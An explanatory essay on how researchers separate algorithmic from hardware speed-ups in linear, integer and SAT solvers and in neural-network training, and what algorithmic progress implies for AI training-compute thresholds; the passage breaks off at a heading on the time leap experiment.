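# Algorithmic progress in solvers and game engines, and what it implies for AI forecasts and compute thresholds

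## How gains from algorithms are separated from gains from hardware

Computers solve many problems far faster than they did twenty years ago, partly because machines carry out more operations per second and partly because programs need fewer operations to reach the same answer. Researchers have tried to separate these two gains for optimisation solvers, which look for the cheapest plan or schedule that meets a list of constraints; SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; programs that play chess and Go; and the neural networks behind current AI.

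The distinction between algorithmic and hardware gains matters to AI forecasters because the two have different sources and may run out at different times. It matters more immediately to lawmakers because some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

### Compute and the two gains

Compute is the amount of calculation spent on a task, counted in operations rather than in time or money. The usual unit in AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A total in FLOP is easily confused with a speed in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A chip half as fast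 would take two weeks to perform the same total.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers by exposing it to data. It excludes the compute used to run the finished model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Where training ends is partly a matter of convention. The European Union's AI Act counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to *Recital 111*, explanatory text that the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial run, known as pre-training, partly because other developers fine-tune the same model many times.

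The hardware gain is how many times faster the same program runs on a newer machine. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which a newer program reduces the compute needed for the same result.

The gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem, as sorting shows. Sherry and Thompson (2021) note in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that a simple method may need 0.5(n² + n) operations to put n file names in alphabetical order, or about 500,000 for 1,000 names. Better methods need roughly n log₂ n operations, or about 10,000, so the algorithmic gain is roughly 50. For a million names, the gain is about 25,000. A single figure for a whole field is therefore an average over the problem sizes included in the test.

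### Why the shares are logarithmic

Running time is the number of operations divided by the machine's speed. It follows that

total gain = (old operations ÷ new operations) × (new speed ÷ old speed)

which is the algorithmic gain times the hardware gain. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, make the same point about AI: researchers have more compute than before and each unit of it does more, so the two trends multiply.

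Take a hardware gain of 20 and an algorithmic gain of 50, which are the rounded averages that Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, report for one family of optimisation solvers. Together they make 1,000. A problem that used to take 1,000 minutes, nearly seventeen hours, would then take these times:

| | Old machine | New machine |
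|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 minutes | 50 minutes |
| New program | 20 minutes | 1 minute |

Minutes saved are a poor way to divide the credit between the new machine and the new program, because each one's share depends on which came first. If the owner buys the machine first, it saves 950 minutes and the program then saves only 49. If the program comes first, it saves 980 minutes and the machine then saves 19. The total saving is 999 minutes either way, but the program's share goes from 5% to 98%.

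Logarithms remove this dependence on order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In base 10, log 1,000 is 3.00, log 20 is 1.30 and log 50 is 1.70. Algorithms account for 1.70 of the 3.00, or 57%, and hardware accounts for the other 43%. Measured in doublings, a thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten, of which about 5.6 came from algorithms and 4.3 from hardware.

These percentages are easy to misread. Without the better program, the owner would have a twentyfold speed-up, which is 2% of the thousandfold one, not 43%. The shares also do not measure the pace of progress. Algorithms would have the same 57% share in a field where machines improved by a factor of 2 and programs by a factor of 2.5, for a total speed-up of only fivefold.

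### Three ways of measuring

The most direct method is to time the old and new programs on the same machine and the same problems. The ratio of the times is the algorithmic gain. Koch and colleagues did this on a modern desktop computer. To measure the hardware gain, they ran an unchanged old program on that computer and on a Pentium III, a processor from around 2000. In the table, the top row shows the hardware comparison and the right-hand column shows the algorithmic one.

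Such a test requires two decisions that affect the result. The first is which program should represent each period, since the fastest solver varies from problem to problem. For each period, Koch and colleagues used a virtual best solver, a hypothetical solver that is as fast on each problem as the fastest of a set of real ones. The second decision is how to average the speedups. If a new program is 10 times faster on one problem and 1,000 times faster on another, the ordinary mean is 505, which mostly reflects the second problem. The geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms, is 100. Solver studies generally report some form of geometric mean.

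A time leap experiment compares the two mixed cells of the table, the new program on the old machine and the old program on the new machine. In the example, the first combination takes 20 minutes and the second takes 50. The ratio of 2.5 is the algorithmic gain divided by the hardware gain, so it shows which gain is larger. Sebastian Stiller proposed the idea as a thought experiment about optimisation solvers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a real version in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using computers from 1999 and 2019 and SAT solvers of similar ages. They counted the problems each combination solved, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. This count ranks the two combinations well enough, but it doesn't translate into a speed-up factor.

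Neural networks need a different approach because training has no exact answer to mark its end. Hernandez and Brown fixed a level of performance and counted the compute needed to reach it. They chose the level of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each later network, they multiplied the FLOP per training picture by the number of pictures in one pass through the data and by the number of passes the network took to match AlexNet. The result does not depend on the speed of the machine. As Hernandez and Brown acknowledge, it also leaves out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of a chip's capacity, which make training cheaper without reducing the number of operations.

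*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a more recent version of this method. It sorts AI models into narrow bands of estimated capability and fits a line to training compute over time within each band. The slope estimates software progress, the yearly fall in training compute needed for a fixed AI capability. This includes better training data as well as better algorithms, since the two are hard to separate by comparing finished models.

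This third method gives rise to two more terms. The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match its performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using a method with a gain of ten over an older method has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP relative to that older method. An effective compute figure means little unless the writer names the older method.

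Researchers often can't rerun the old program at the scale that matters, so they estimate the gain from algorithms by subtraction. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, describes estimating software progress as overall progress minus a rough allowance for hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that this is the usual practice in AI and compares it to the way economists credit technology with whatever growth they can't explain by other inputs. Any error in the allowance for compute therefore becomes an error in the estimate for algorithms. The simplest version also assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. But gains from training methods can be scale-dependent, meaning that their size changes with the amount of compute used, much as the gain in the sorting example grew with the length of the list. *On the Origin of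 Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that measured gains in language models depend strongly on both the scale and the method chosen for comparison. If so, some of what looks like steady improvement in algorithms is really the effect of larger training runs.

### Three recurring weaknesses

All of these methods depend on the test problems. Koch and colleagues point out that the more easy problems a study excludes, the larger the speed-up it finds. This is partly because a problem that took the old solver two seconds leaves little room for improvement. Developers also tune new solvers on the public test collections, which favours the new solvers in comparisons. The choice of fields introduces another selection effect. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US President wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from processors, but Sherry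 and Thompson object that the evidence came from linear solvers alone. Grace advises trusting competitions over studies that look back at known successes, and treating many of the available figures as optimistic.

Speed-ups are also hard to measure on problems that the old program never solves. If the experimenter stops the old program after an hour and the new one needs a second, recording one hour gives a speed-up of 3,600. Stopping after a full day gives 86,400. The true ratio may be larger than either by an unknown amount. Some studies record each failure as ten times the limit. Koch and colleagues warn that choices like these let an experimenter produce almost any speed-up. They instead report the average speed-up on problems that both generations solve and the proportion that only the new generation solves, which seems the right solution. The same problem arises in AI whenever a system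 does something that no earlier system could do, because there is no earlier training run to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown think that measured efficiency gains miss a large part of progress for this reason.

The last weakness arises when programs are written to suit the machines of their day. The table above assumes that both programs gain a factor of 20 from the new machine. But a modern program designed for several processor cores and plenty of memory might take 100 minutes on the old machine instead of 20. The total gain is still 1,000, but the algorithmic gain is 50 when measured on the new machine and only 10 on the old one, so the logarithmic share of algorithms is 57% or 33%. Sometimes one cell of the table has to stay empty because new code that relies on recent processor instructions won't run on old hardware.

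Even the ranking of two programs by speed can change from one machine to another. *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Clique* (2012) compares programs that search a network for the largest group of points all connected to one another. One program was typically twice as fast as its rival on the main test machine, but on another machine it was slower more often than not.

### What this has to do with thresholds

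A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law or agreement places duties on a model or its developer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the AI Act's threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP, about what a thousand A100 chips would perform in a year at their rated speed. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because training compute is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training begins, and it tracks capability, though crudely. A hardware gain makes each FLOP cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold, but it doesn't change what a given number of FLOP can produce. An algorithmic gain reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If that falls tenfold, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵, and a threshold between those two figures no longer covers it. Regulators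 could lower the threshold in response, but Barnett worries that this works only while training still needs a cluster of chips large enough for governments to monitor, and that with enough algorithmic progress a single consumer graphics chip might suffice.

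## Linear and integer programming solvers

Airlines, factories and power companies plan with linear and integer programs, the two main kinds of problem that optimisation solvers handle. Vendors have sold these solvers for decades and collected thousands of test problems from customers, so researchers can still time some old versions against new ones.

### Linear programs

Suppose a workshop makes desks and cabinets. A desk earns $500 and takes six hours of labour and one sheet of plywood. A cabinet earns $400 and takes four hours and two sheets. The workshop has 24 hours and six sheets a week. With x desks and y cabinets, the task is to

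maximise 500x + 400y

subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with x and y at least 0

This is a linear program because the profit and the limits involve only sums of the variables multiplied by fixed numbers. On a graph, the plans within the limits fill a four-sided area, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. That plan is to make 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets a week for a profit of $2,100, assuming the workshop can finish the half cabinet the following week.

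The simplex method, which the mathematician George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher profit. It might start from a plan to make nothing, then move to 4 desks ($2,000) and then to 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets ($2,100). The next corner is 3 cabinets and no desks, which earns only $1,200, so the method stops. It can safely stop there because, in a linear program, if no neighbouring corner is better, no other plan is better either.

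Real problems can have millions of variables and far too many corners to list. Barrier methods, or interior-point methods, move through the inside of the region instead of following its edges. They became practical after Narendra Karmarkar published a fast version in 1984. Each step takes a lot of computation because the solver has to solve a large system of equations. A final phase called crossover moves the answer to an exact corner.

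The dual simplex method instead starts with a plan that would be at least as profitable as the best allowed plan but breaks some of the limits, and it fixes these violations one at a time. This is useful when someone adds a limit to an already solved problem, because the old best plan is this kind of starting point.

The choice between these methods can affect solving time more than the choice of machine. *Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022) gives times for an airline's fleet-assignment problem from the late 1980s, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. All the runs used the same version of the CPLEX solver on the same type of workstation. The original simplex method took 27,765 seconds, or nearly eight hours, and the barrier method took 1,400 seconds. The dual simplex method took 2,440 seconds with a simple rule for choosing its next step and 273 seconds with a better rule, which made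 it about 100 times faster than the original simplex method.

### Integer programs

If the workshop has to deliver whole pieces of furniture each week, x and y must be whole numbers and the problem becomes an integer program. If only some of the variables must be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer program. Most planning problems in practice are of this kind, because they include yes-or-no decisions such as whether to open a warehouse.

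Rounding the number of cabinets does not give the best whole-number plan. Rounding 1.5 up to 2 would take 26 hours of labour, more than is available, and rounding down to 1 gives a profit of $1,900. The best plan is 4 desks and no cabinets, for $2,000.

Solvers find such plans by branch-and-bound search. The solver first drops the whole-number rule and gets the linear answer, $2,100, which is an upper bound on what any whole-number plan can earn. It then splits the problem in two. In one branch the workshop makes at least 2 cabinets, and the linear answer is 2 of each for $1,800. In the other it makes at most 1 cabinet, and the linear answer is 3⅓ desks and 1 cabinet for about $2,067. The solver splits this second branch again, into at most 3 desks ($1,900) and at least 4 ($2,000). All the remaining answers are whole numbers, so $2,000 is the best. The solver solved five linear programs,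 which are the nodes of a search tree, with the first as the root node.

A cutting plane is an extra limit that removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number plan. Adding the labour limit to twice the plywood limit gives 8x + 8y ≤ 36, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Because x + y must be a whole number, it can be at most 4. With this new limit, the linear answer is 4 desks and no cabinets, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

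Two other techniques shrink the search. Preprocessing, or presolve, simplifies the problem before the search begins. For example, if the storeroom held ten pieces of furniture, the solver could delete that limit, because 24 hours of labour is enough for only six. Heuristics are quick methods for finding a decent plan early. If one found the plan with 4 desks at the start, the solver could discard the branch worth $1,800, and also the $2,067 branch, because every whole-number plan earns a multiple of $100.

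### Bixby's measurements

Robert Bixby wrote the original CPLEX and later co-founded the company behind its rival, Gurobi. In a 2002 study that Koch and colleagues quote, he attributed a thousandfold speedup in solving linear programs up to 2001 to machines and another thousandfold to algorithms. The combined speedup is a millionfold, enough to cut a year of computing to about half a minute.

Bixby updated the figures in 2004. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) puts the gain from 1988 to 2004 at a factor of 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from hardware, which multiply to about 5.3 million. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52% of the combined gain.

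The factor of 3,300 compares the original simplex method with whichever of the three modern methods was fastest on each problem. Someone with a new problem doesn't know which method will be fastest, and has to guess or run all three. The figures also come from a person who sold the software. Still, the airline problem shows how much the choice of method could matter even on a problem of modest size.

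Few people expected these gains. According to Bixby, specialists in the mid-1980s considered the simplex method mature after nearly 40 years of work. Karmarkar's paper revived the field, and competition from barrier methods led developers to improve the simplex method too.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

*Designing a Digital Future*, the 2010 report of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cites a much larger number from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

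These numbers match a single test described in Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). The problem had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started running the 1988 version of CPLEX on it, using a PC with a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 processor. The run finished after 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

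The algorithmic gain of about 43,500 was therefore measured, but the 82 years was calculated by multiplying 29.8 days by a hardware factor of 1,000. With Bixby's own hardware factor of 1,600, the 1988 time would be 130 years and the total speed-up 70 million. An ordinary computer of 1988 probably could not have run the problem at all. Koch and colleagues mention that in 1999 the largest linear program that would fit on a PC with 512 megabytes of memory had about 1.7 million variables, roughly as many as this one.

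The production problem was also unusual, with an algorithmic gain 13 times Bixby's average of 3,300, probably partly because it was so large. Koch and colleagues summarise a comparison of solver versions from 1997 to 2001 in which the average gain was a factor of 2.3 over 677 linear programs, but over 20 for those with more than 500,000 constraints. The production problem gained a factor of 91 between 1997 and 2003. It is a fair illustration of what better algorithms can do for a large linear program, but a poor estimate of the gain for linear programs in general, let alone for other kinds of algorithm.

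The rapid gains ended at about the time of that test. In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard methods for linear programs had essentially not improved since 2004, and in 2017 Bixby was still warning of little progress. By 2022 Bixby wrote that the standstill had lasted from 2004 to about 2015, and estimated that simplex methods had since become about three times faster on large problems.

The standstill mattered for integer programs too, because branch-and-bound solves a linear program at every node. Bixby estimated that about 2% of real-world integer problems could not be solved because their linear programs took too long. In one scheduling problem, the first linear program took 18 hours to solve, and the search took 92 days to find a usable plan.

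### A factor of 29,000 for integer programs

*Designing a Digital Future* also gives a roughly 30,000-fold algorithmic gain for mixed-integer programs between 1991 and 2008. This figure comes from a much broader test in 2007, when Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX on nearly 1,900 real-world problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the one before, averaged the speed-ups over the problems that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the averages together. The product was a little over 29,000.

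Multiplying the speed-ups from each step gives a different answer from comparing the first version with the last. Suppose the time limit is 10,000 seconds. Version 1 solves problem A in 100 seconds, and versions 2 and 3 solve it in 10. Only version 3 solves problem B, in 1,000 seconds. Only problem A counts in the first step, which gives a speed-up of 10. Both problems count in the second step, with speed-ups of 1 and 10, and their geometric mean is about 3.2. The product of the two steps is about 32. Comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives a speed-up of 10 on each problem, so the average is 10.

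The difference is very large in real solvers. Koch and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Lodi, which compared the first and last of these CPLEX versions directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 67.9. This figure is surely too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of a similar set of problems within 30,000 seconds, so the time limit capped the measured speed-up on most problems. Bixby's product captures more of the progress because it includes hard problems as soon as one version can solve them, but no fixed set of problems became 29,000 times faster in the test.

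The largest single gain in Bixby's test came in 1998, when one version of CPLEX was more than ten times faster than its predecessor. The gain came from old ideas. Mathematicians had worked on cutting planes since the 1950s, and by the 1980s two research groups had shown that they worked on practical problems. Bixby's explanation is that commercial developers had ignored almost thirty years of theory and then decided to add as much of it as they could. A sudden algorithmic gain in a product can therefore reflect a decision to use old research, so it is weak evidence of how fast researchers were finding new ideas at the time.

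Bixby later added a factor of 43 for Gurobi's versions from 2009 to 2017, which brings the algorithmic gain since 1991 to about 1.3 million. Bixby also asked audiences whether they would rather have the 2017 solver on a 1991 machine or the 1991 solver on a 2017 machine, and estimated that the new solver on the old machine would be about 300 times faster. That estimate is calculated from the chained figures, so it has the same weaknesses.

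### Solvers of 2001 and 2020 on the same machine

Koch and colleagues measured progress over the next two decades, using solvers from several vendors. Their old group consisted of CPLEX 7.0 from 2000, Xpress 14.10 from 2002 and, for linear programs, MOSEK 3.2 from 2003. The new group had CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, all from 2019 or 2020, plus MOSEK 8.1 and a Chinese solver, COPT 1.4, for linear programs. Following the virtual best solver method, they used each group's fastest time on each problem.

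The team had trouble finding machines and software that worked together. The new solvers would not run on 32-bit computers from 2001, and the old ones failed on one of the newer systems. They eventually used a borrowed 870-megahertz Pentium III and an eight-core Intel i7 from about 2018 with 64 gigabytes of memory.

To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues needed a program that had not changed. One test ran the barrier method of CPLEX 7.0 on 33 linear programs, and it was 21 times faster on the i7, with a range from 16 to 47. The other used a simplex routine for network problems, such as moving goods along roads at the lowest cost. The old and new versions of CPLEX took the same number of steps in this routine, so it had probably not changed in twenty years. Their slides on the study give an average over 16 problems of 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 56 on the i7, a gain of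 about 20.

That figure is for an i7 running no other work. When the team kept the whole processor busy with other work, the average time rose to 121 seconds and the gain fell to between 9 and 10. A modern processor's cores share its memory connection and power supply, so a single program runs fastest when nothing else is running on the chip.

To measure the algorithmic gain, Koch and colleagues ran the old and new solvers on the i7, with up to 24 hours for each problem. They excluded problems that were too quick to time properly or that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours. Both groups solved 56 of the 60 linear programs, and the new solvers were about nine times faster on average. For integer programs, the speedup was about 50-fold, or 22% a year, but the comparison covered only 105 of the 339 problems because the old solvers failed on the rest.

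Individual results vary widely around these averages. On one airline crew problem, the old and new solvers took about the same time. Koch and colleagues also list some total speed-ups, from the old solvers on the Pentium III to the new ones on the i7, which range from 33 to 43,725 times. The largest was on a problem whose solution time fell from more than 32 hours to under three seconds. The old search went through 28,354 nodes, while the new solvers solved it at the root node.

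The factor of nine for linear programs can be reconciled with Bixby's standstill, because the comparison starts around 2001, before the standstill began, and ends after the recovery that Bixby described in 2022. Koch and colleagues add that individual methods in individual solvers often didn't get faster at all, although the best available combination of solver and method did.

Some of the gain also came from extra cores. The new solvers could use up to eight cores on every problem, while the old ones used a single core except in some barrier runs. The factors of nine and 50 measure gains in time, so they include any speedup from the extra cores. The saving in operations, which matters for compute, must be smaller on any problem where the extra cores helped.

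### How a speed-up of 37 becomes 8,125

On MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of 240 integer benchmark problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a full day each on the modern machine. A single average for the whole collection needs some stand-in for the times they never recorded. Koch and colleagues tried several and got these "speed-ups":

| Time recorded for an unsolved problem | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
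|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37 | 335 |
| Ten times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| A hundred times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

Every cell in the table uses the same solvers and problems. The numbers grow because the penalty for failing to solve a problem applies almost entirely to the old solvers. If they fail on two-thirds of the problems, multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies their geometric mean by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. In the table, each tenfold increase in the penalty raises the result by a factor of five or six.

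The lowest figure, 37, is close to the factor of 50 for problems that both groups solved, but this is partly luck, because a ten-minute time limit would probably have produced a lower figure.

### Problems that become solvable for the first time

The 149 failures are better evidence of progress than any of these averages. The new solvers finished 123 of them in under ten minutes and all but two in under an hour, and the average time was 104 seconds. Each of the three new integer solvers could handle 105 of the 149 within six hours, so this result did not depend on one exceptional program.

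Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives 830, but Koch and colleagues reject this as a speed-up because the old solvers' true times are unknown. A speed-up figure would also not describe the benefit to a company that can now get a schedule in two minutes when before it got none.

A faster machine would have done little for these problems. Koch and colleagues found that giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of two, which has the same effect as a machine twelve times as fast, added only 14 solved problems to a test set of hundreds. The likely reason is that search trees can grow exponentially. In the worst case, each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations to check. A machine a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more decisions in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A new cutting plane that removes most of the tree can help far more.

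According to Koch and colleagues, the first solution to a typical integer problem almost always comes from a better algorithm. Algorithms and machines then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, and after that most of the gains come from hardware. A study that includes only problems both generations can solve misses the first stage, where algorithms contribute most. The factor of 50 therefore probably understates algorithmic progress, despite the bias from tuning and extra cores.

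Linear programs show a milder version of the same pattern. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers could finish nearly all of those in the study, except for some that were too large. One linear program with about 29 million variables became public in January 2008, when no solver could handle it. In April 2009, an engineer solved it with CPLEX after 139 days of computing. About a decade later, modern software on an 88-core machine solved it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times faster. No meaningful speed-up can be calculated between January 2008 and April 2009, because there was no earlier solution time to compare against.

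Despite algorithmic progress, five problems from a 2003 collection were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote. Researchers had used 103,680 processor cores on one of them and found better solutions, but had not proved that any was optimal.

### Why more cores help integer solvers little

Since the mid-2000s, chip makers have added cores more readily than they have made each core faster. A solver can use extra cores to explore several nodes of the search tree at once. But cutting planes, presolve and heuristics nearly all work by reducing the number of nodes, so as these algorithms improve, extra cores have less work to share. A problem solved at the root node leaves no tree to divide among cores. The old solvers finished two of the 339 integer problems at the root, and the new ones finished 25.

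Solvers can also use extra cores at the root by running the simplex and barrier methods side by side and taking whichever answer arrives first. This protects against a bad choice of method, but it wastes computation when the usual method would have finished first anyway, and all the runs compete for the same memory. On four of the 13 newly solvable problems that took the new solvers more than half an hour, a solver using one core beat every solver using eight.

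Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware gains for these solvers have mostly stopped, while every new release still brings significant algorithmic gains. They also see diminishing returns in algorithms, since each new idea helps a smaller group of problems than the last.

Very large numbers of cores sometimes make unsolved problems solvable. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called ParaSCIP that used up to 80,000 supercomputer cores to solve 14 previously unsolved integer problems. Koch and colleagues, who knew of this line of work, thought it would help with few problems, and the ParaSCIP result is at least consistent with that view.

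### GPUs and linear programs

When Koch and colleagues published their study, they knew of no leading solver that used graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. A GPU has thousands of small cores and works best when all of them carry out the same instruction on different data. Simplex and barrier methods are poorly suited to this because they repeatedly solve systems of equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, and many of the steps have to wait for earlier ones. Huang and colleagues report that in 2023 Gurobi gave this mismatch as a reason for not using GPUs.

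The change came from a different method, primal-dual hybrid gradient, which the solver PDLP uses. In the workshop example, it would set a price for labour and a price for plywood. In each round, it raises the planned output of any product that earns more than its labour and plywood cost at current prices, and lowers the planned output of any product that earns less. It then raises the price of labour or plywood if the plan needs more than the workshop has, and lowers the price if some would be left over. The prices settle at $75 an hour for labour and $50 a sheet for plywood. At those prices, a desk costs the $500 it earns and a cabinet costs the $400 it earns, so there is no reason to change the plan. Occasional restarts keep the plan and the prices from circling around the answer.

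Each round consists mostly of multiplying a large table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which a GPU can spread over its cores, and no round requires solving a system of equations. But the method may need very many rounds, especially for a precise answer. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang wrote a GPU version called cuPDLP, and NVIDIA has its own GPU solver, cuOpt.

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has run public solver benchmarks for more than two decades. His talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), whose slides now include results up to March 2026, compares ordinary and GPU solvers on 65 linear programs. Solvers had to find an optimal solution and a dual solution that proves it optimal, but the optimal solution did not have to be a vertex of the feasible region. The table gives some of the results as shifted geometric means, which reduce the influence of very short times.

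| Solver | Hardware | Average time (seconds) | Solved, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Intel processor, 2025 | 25.3 | 65 |
| PDLP | Intel processor, 2025 | 421 | 50 |
| cuPDLP | NVIDIA H100 GPU, 2025 | 47.1 | 56 |
| cuOpt | NVIDIA H100 GPU, 2025 | 22.4 | 62 |
| COPT, GPU version | NVIDIA H100 GPU, 2025 | 21.2 | 64 |
| cuOpt | NVIDIA B200 GPU, 2026 | 18.0 | 61 |
| COPT, GPU version | NVIDIA B200 GPU, 2026 | 15.1 | 64 |

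On an ordinary processor, PDLP was about 17 times slower than COPT. A related GPU solver, cuPDLP, was only about twice as slow as COPT, and the best GPU solvers were slightly ahead of it in 2025 and further ahead in 2026. The new method would have been slower than the older ones on the old hardware, and the older methods can't make good use of GPUs, so any division of the credit between algorithms and hardware is arbitrary. Measured by compute, the new method may not be an algorithmic gain at all, since it probably performs more operations than the older methods. It is faster because a GPU can perform so many of them at once.

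The average gain is modest, given that the comparison is between a data-centre GPU and an ordinary processor. The comparison also omits three of the strongest commercial solvers, CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi used a selection of 99 problems to advertise large leads over the other two, then apologised. IBM and FICO, which own CPLEX and Xpress respectively, then withdrew from Mittelmann's benchmarks, and Mittelmann removed Gurobi's numbers as well.

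GPUs look more impressive on very large problems. In 2026 Mittelmann tried four GPU solvers on twelve linear programs with between 6 million and 250 million variables. Eleven of the twelve were solved by at least one solver, taking from about two to 41 minutes. No single solver was reliable, though. The GPU version of COPT was fastest on four problems but ran out of memory on seven of the others.

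Precision is a further limitation. Huang and colleagues note that GPU solvers generally work to a tolerance of about one part in 10,000. In Mittelmann's tests on quadratic programs, which allow squares and products of variables in the objective, cuOpt solved 19 of 21 problems at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. At the tighter tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it solved 13, and the average time was more than eight times as long.

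Integer programming has not had a comparable revival. GPUs are poorly suited to searching a tree whose branches need different calculations, and branch-and-bound depends on restarting quickly from an exact corner solution. In a 2026 test on 233 integer problems, cuOpt on an H100 found a usable plan for 225, and a composite of commercial solvers found one for 227. But cuOpt took much longer to reach good plans, and it proved its plan was the best for only 57 problems, compared with 180 for the commercial composite and 97 for HiGHS, a free solver running on an ordinary processor.

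## SAT solvers

SAT solvers only have to determine whether any plan meets the conditions, whereas optimisation solvers must find the best one. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuits and software, and mathematicians have used them to settle open problems. Developers have entered their solvers in regular competitions since 2002, so there is a record of what the best programs of each period could do.

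### The satisfiability problem

Suppose a manager has to fill a shift under three rules:

1. Ann or Bob works.
2. If Ann works, Cara works.
3. Bob and Cara do not both work.

With A for "Ann works" and so on, the rules become three clauses:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true, and the formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause hold. This formula is satisfiable because two of the eight possible shifts obey all the rules: Ann and Cara without Bob, and Bob alone.

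A formula with 300 variables has about 10⁹⁰ combinations of true and false. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But formulas from real applications have a lot of structure, and good solvers can handle some with millions of variables.

### Backtracking and clause learning

Until the late 1990s, most solvers that could prove a formula unsatisfiable used DPLL, a method from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and returns to the last guess when it reaches a contradiction. Working out what follows is called unit propagation. If all but one part of a clause is false, the remaining part must be true. If the solver guesses that Ann works, then Cara must work under rule 2, and so Bob can't work under rule 3. One guess therefore settles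 the whole shift.

The trouble with DPLL is that it keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose the manager adds four rules:

4. If Ann and Dan both work, Eve works.
5. Ann, Dan and Eve do not all work.
6. If Ann works without Dan, Fay works.
7. If Ann works without Dan, Fay does not work.

Ann now can't work, with or without Dan. But suppose the solver guesses that Ann works, then guesses about ten other employees these rules don't affect, and only then guesses that Dan works. Rule 4 requires Eve to work, which breaks rule 5. The solver then tries leaving Dan off the shift, but rule 6 requires Fay to work, which breaks rule 7. DPLL then changes its guess about the tenth employee and runs into the same two contradictions. In the worst case, it tries all 1,024 combinations of the ten and reaches 2,048 contradictions before it drops its guess that Ann works.

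Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, looks for the cause of each contradiction. After the first contradiction, the solver traces Eve's presence back to rule 4 and finds that only the guesses about Ann and Dan mattered. It adds a new clause, "Ann and Dan do not both work", and jumps back over the ten irrelevant guesses to the one about Ann. The new clause immediately takes Dan off the shift, rule 6 puts Fay on it, and rule 7 fails. The solver then learns that Ann does not work, after two contradictions instead of 2,048. Rules 1 and 3 now put Bob on the shift and keep Cara off it.

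DPLL would also have needed only two contradictions if it had guessed about Dan straight after Ann, so the order of guesses matters a great deal. The solver GRASP introduced clause learning in 1996. In 2001 Chaff added a rule for choosing the next guess, which is quick to compute and favours variables involved in recent contradictions, and a way to do unit propagation without looking at most of the clauses. According to the overview *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, solvers of this kind were up to a hundred times faster than any other approach on problems from hardware and software checking. Clause learning can use a lot of memory, since a long search produces a huge number of learned clauses, so the solver has to keep deleting the less useful ones.

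### The time leap experiment

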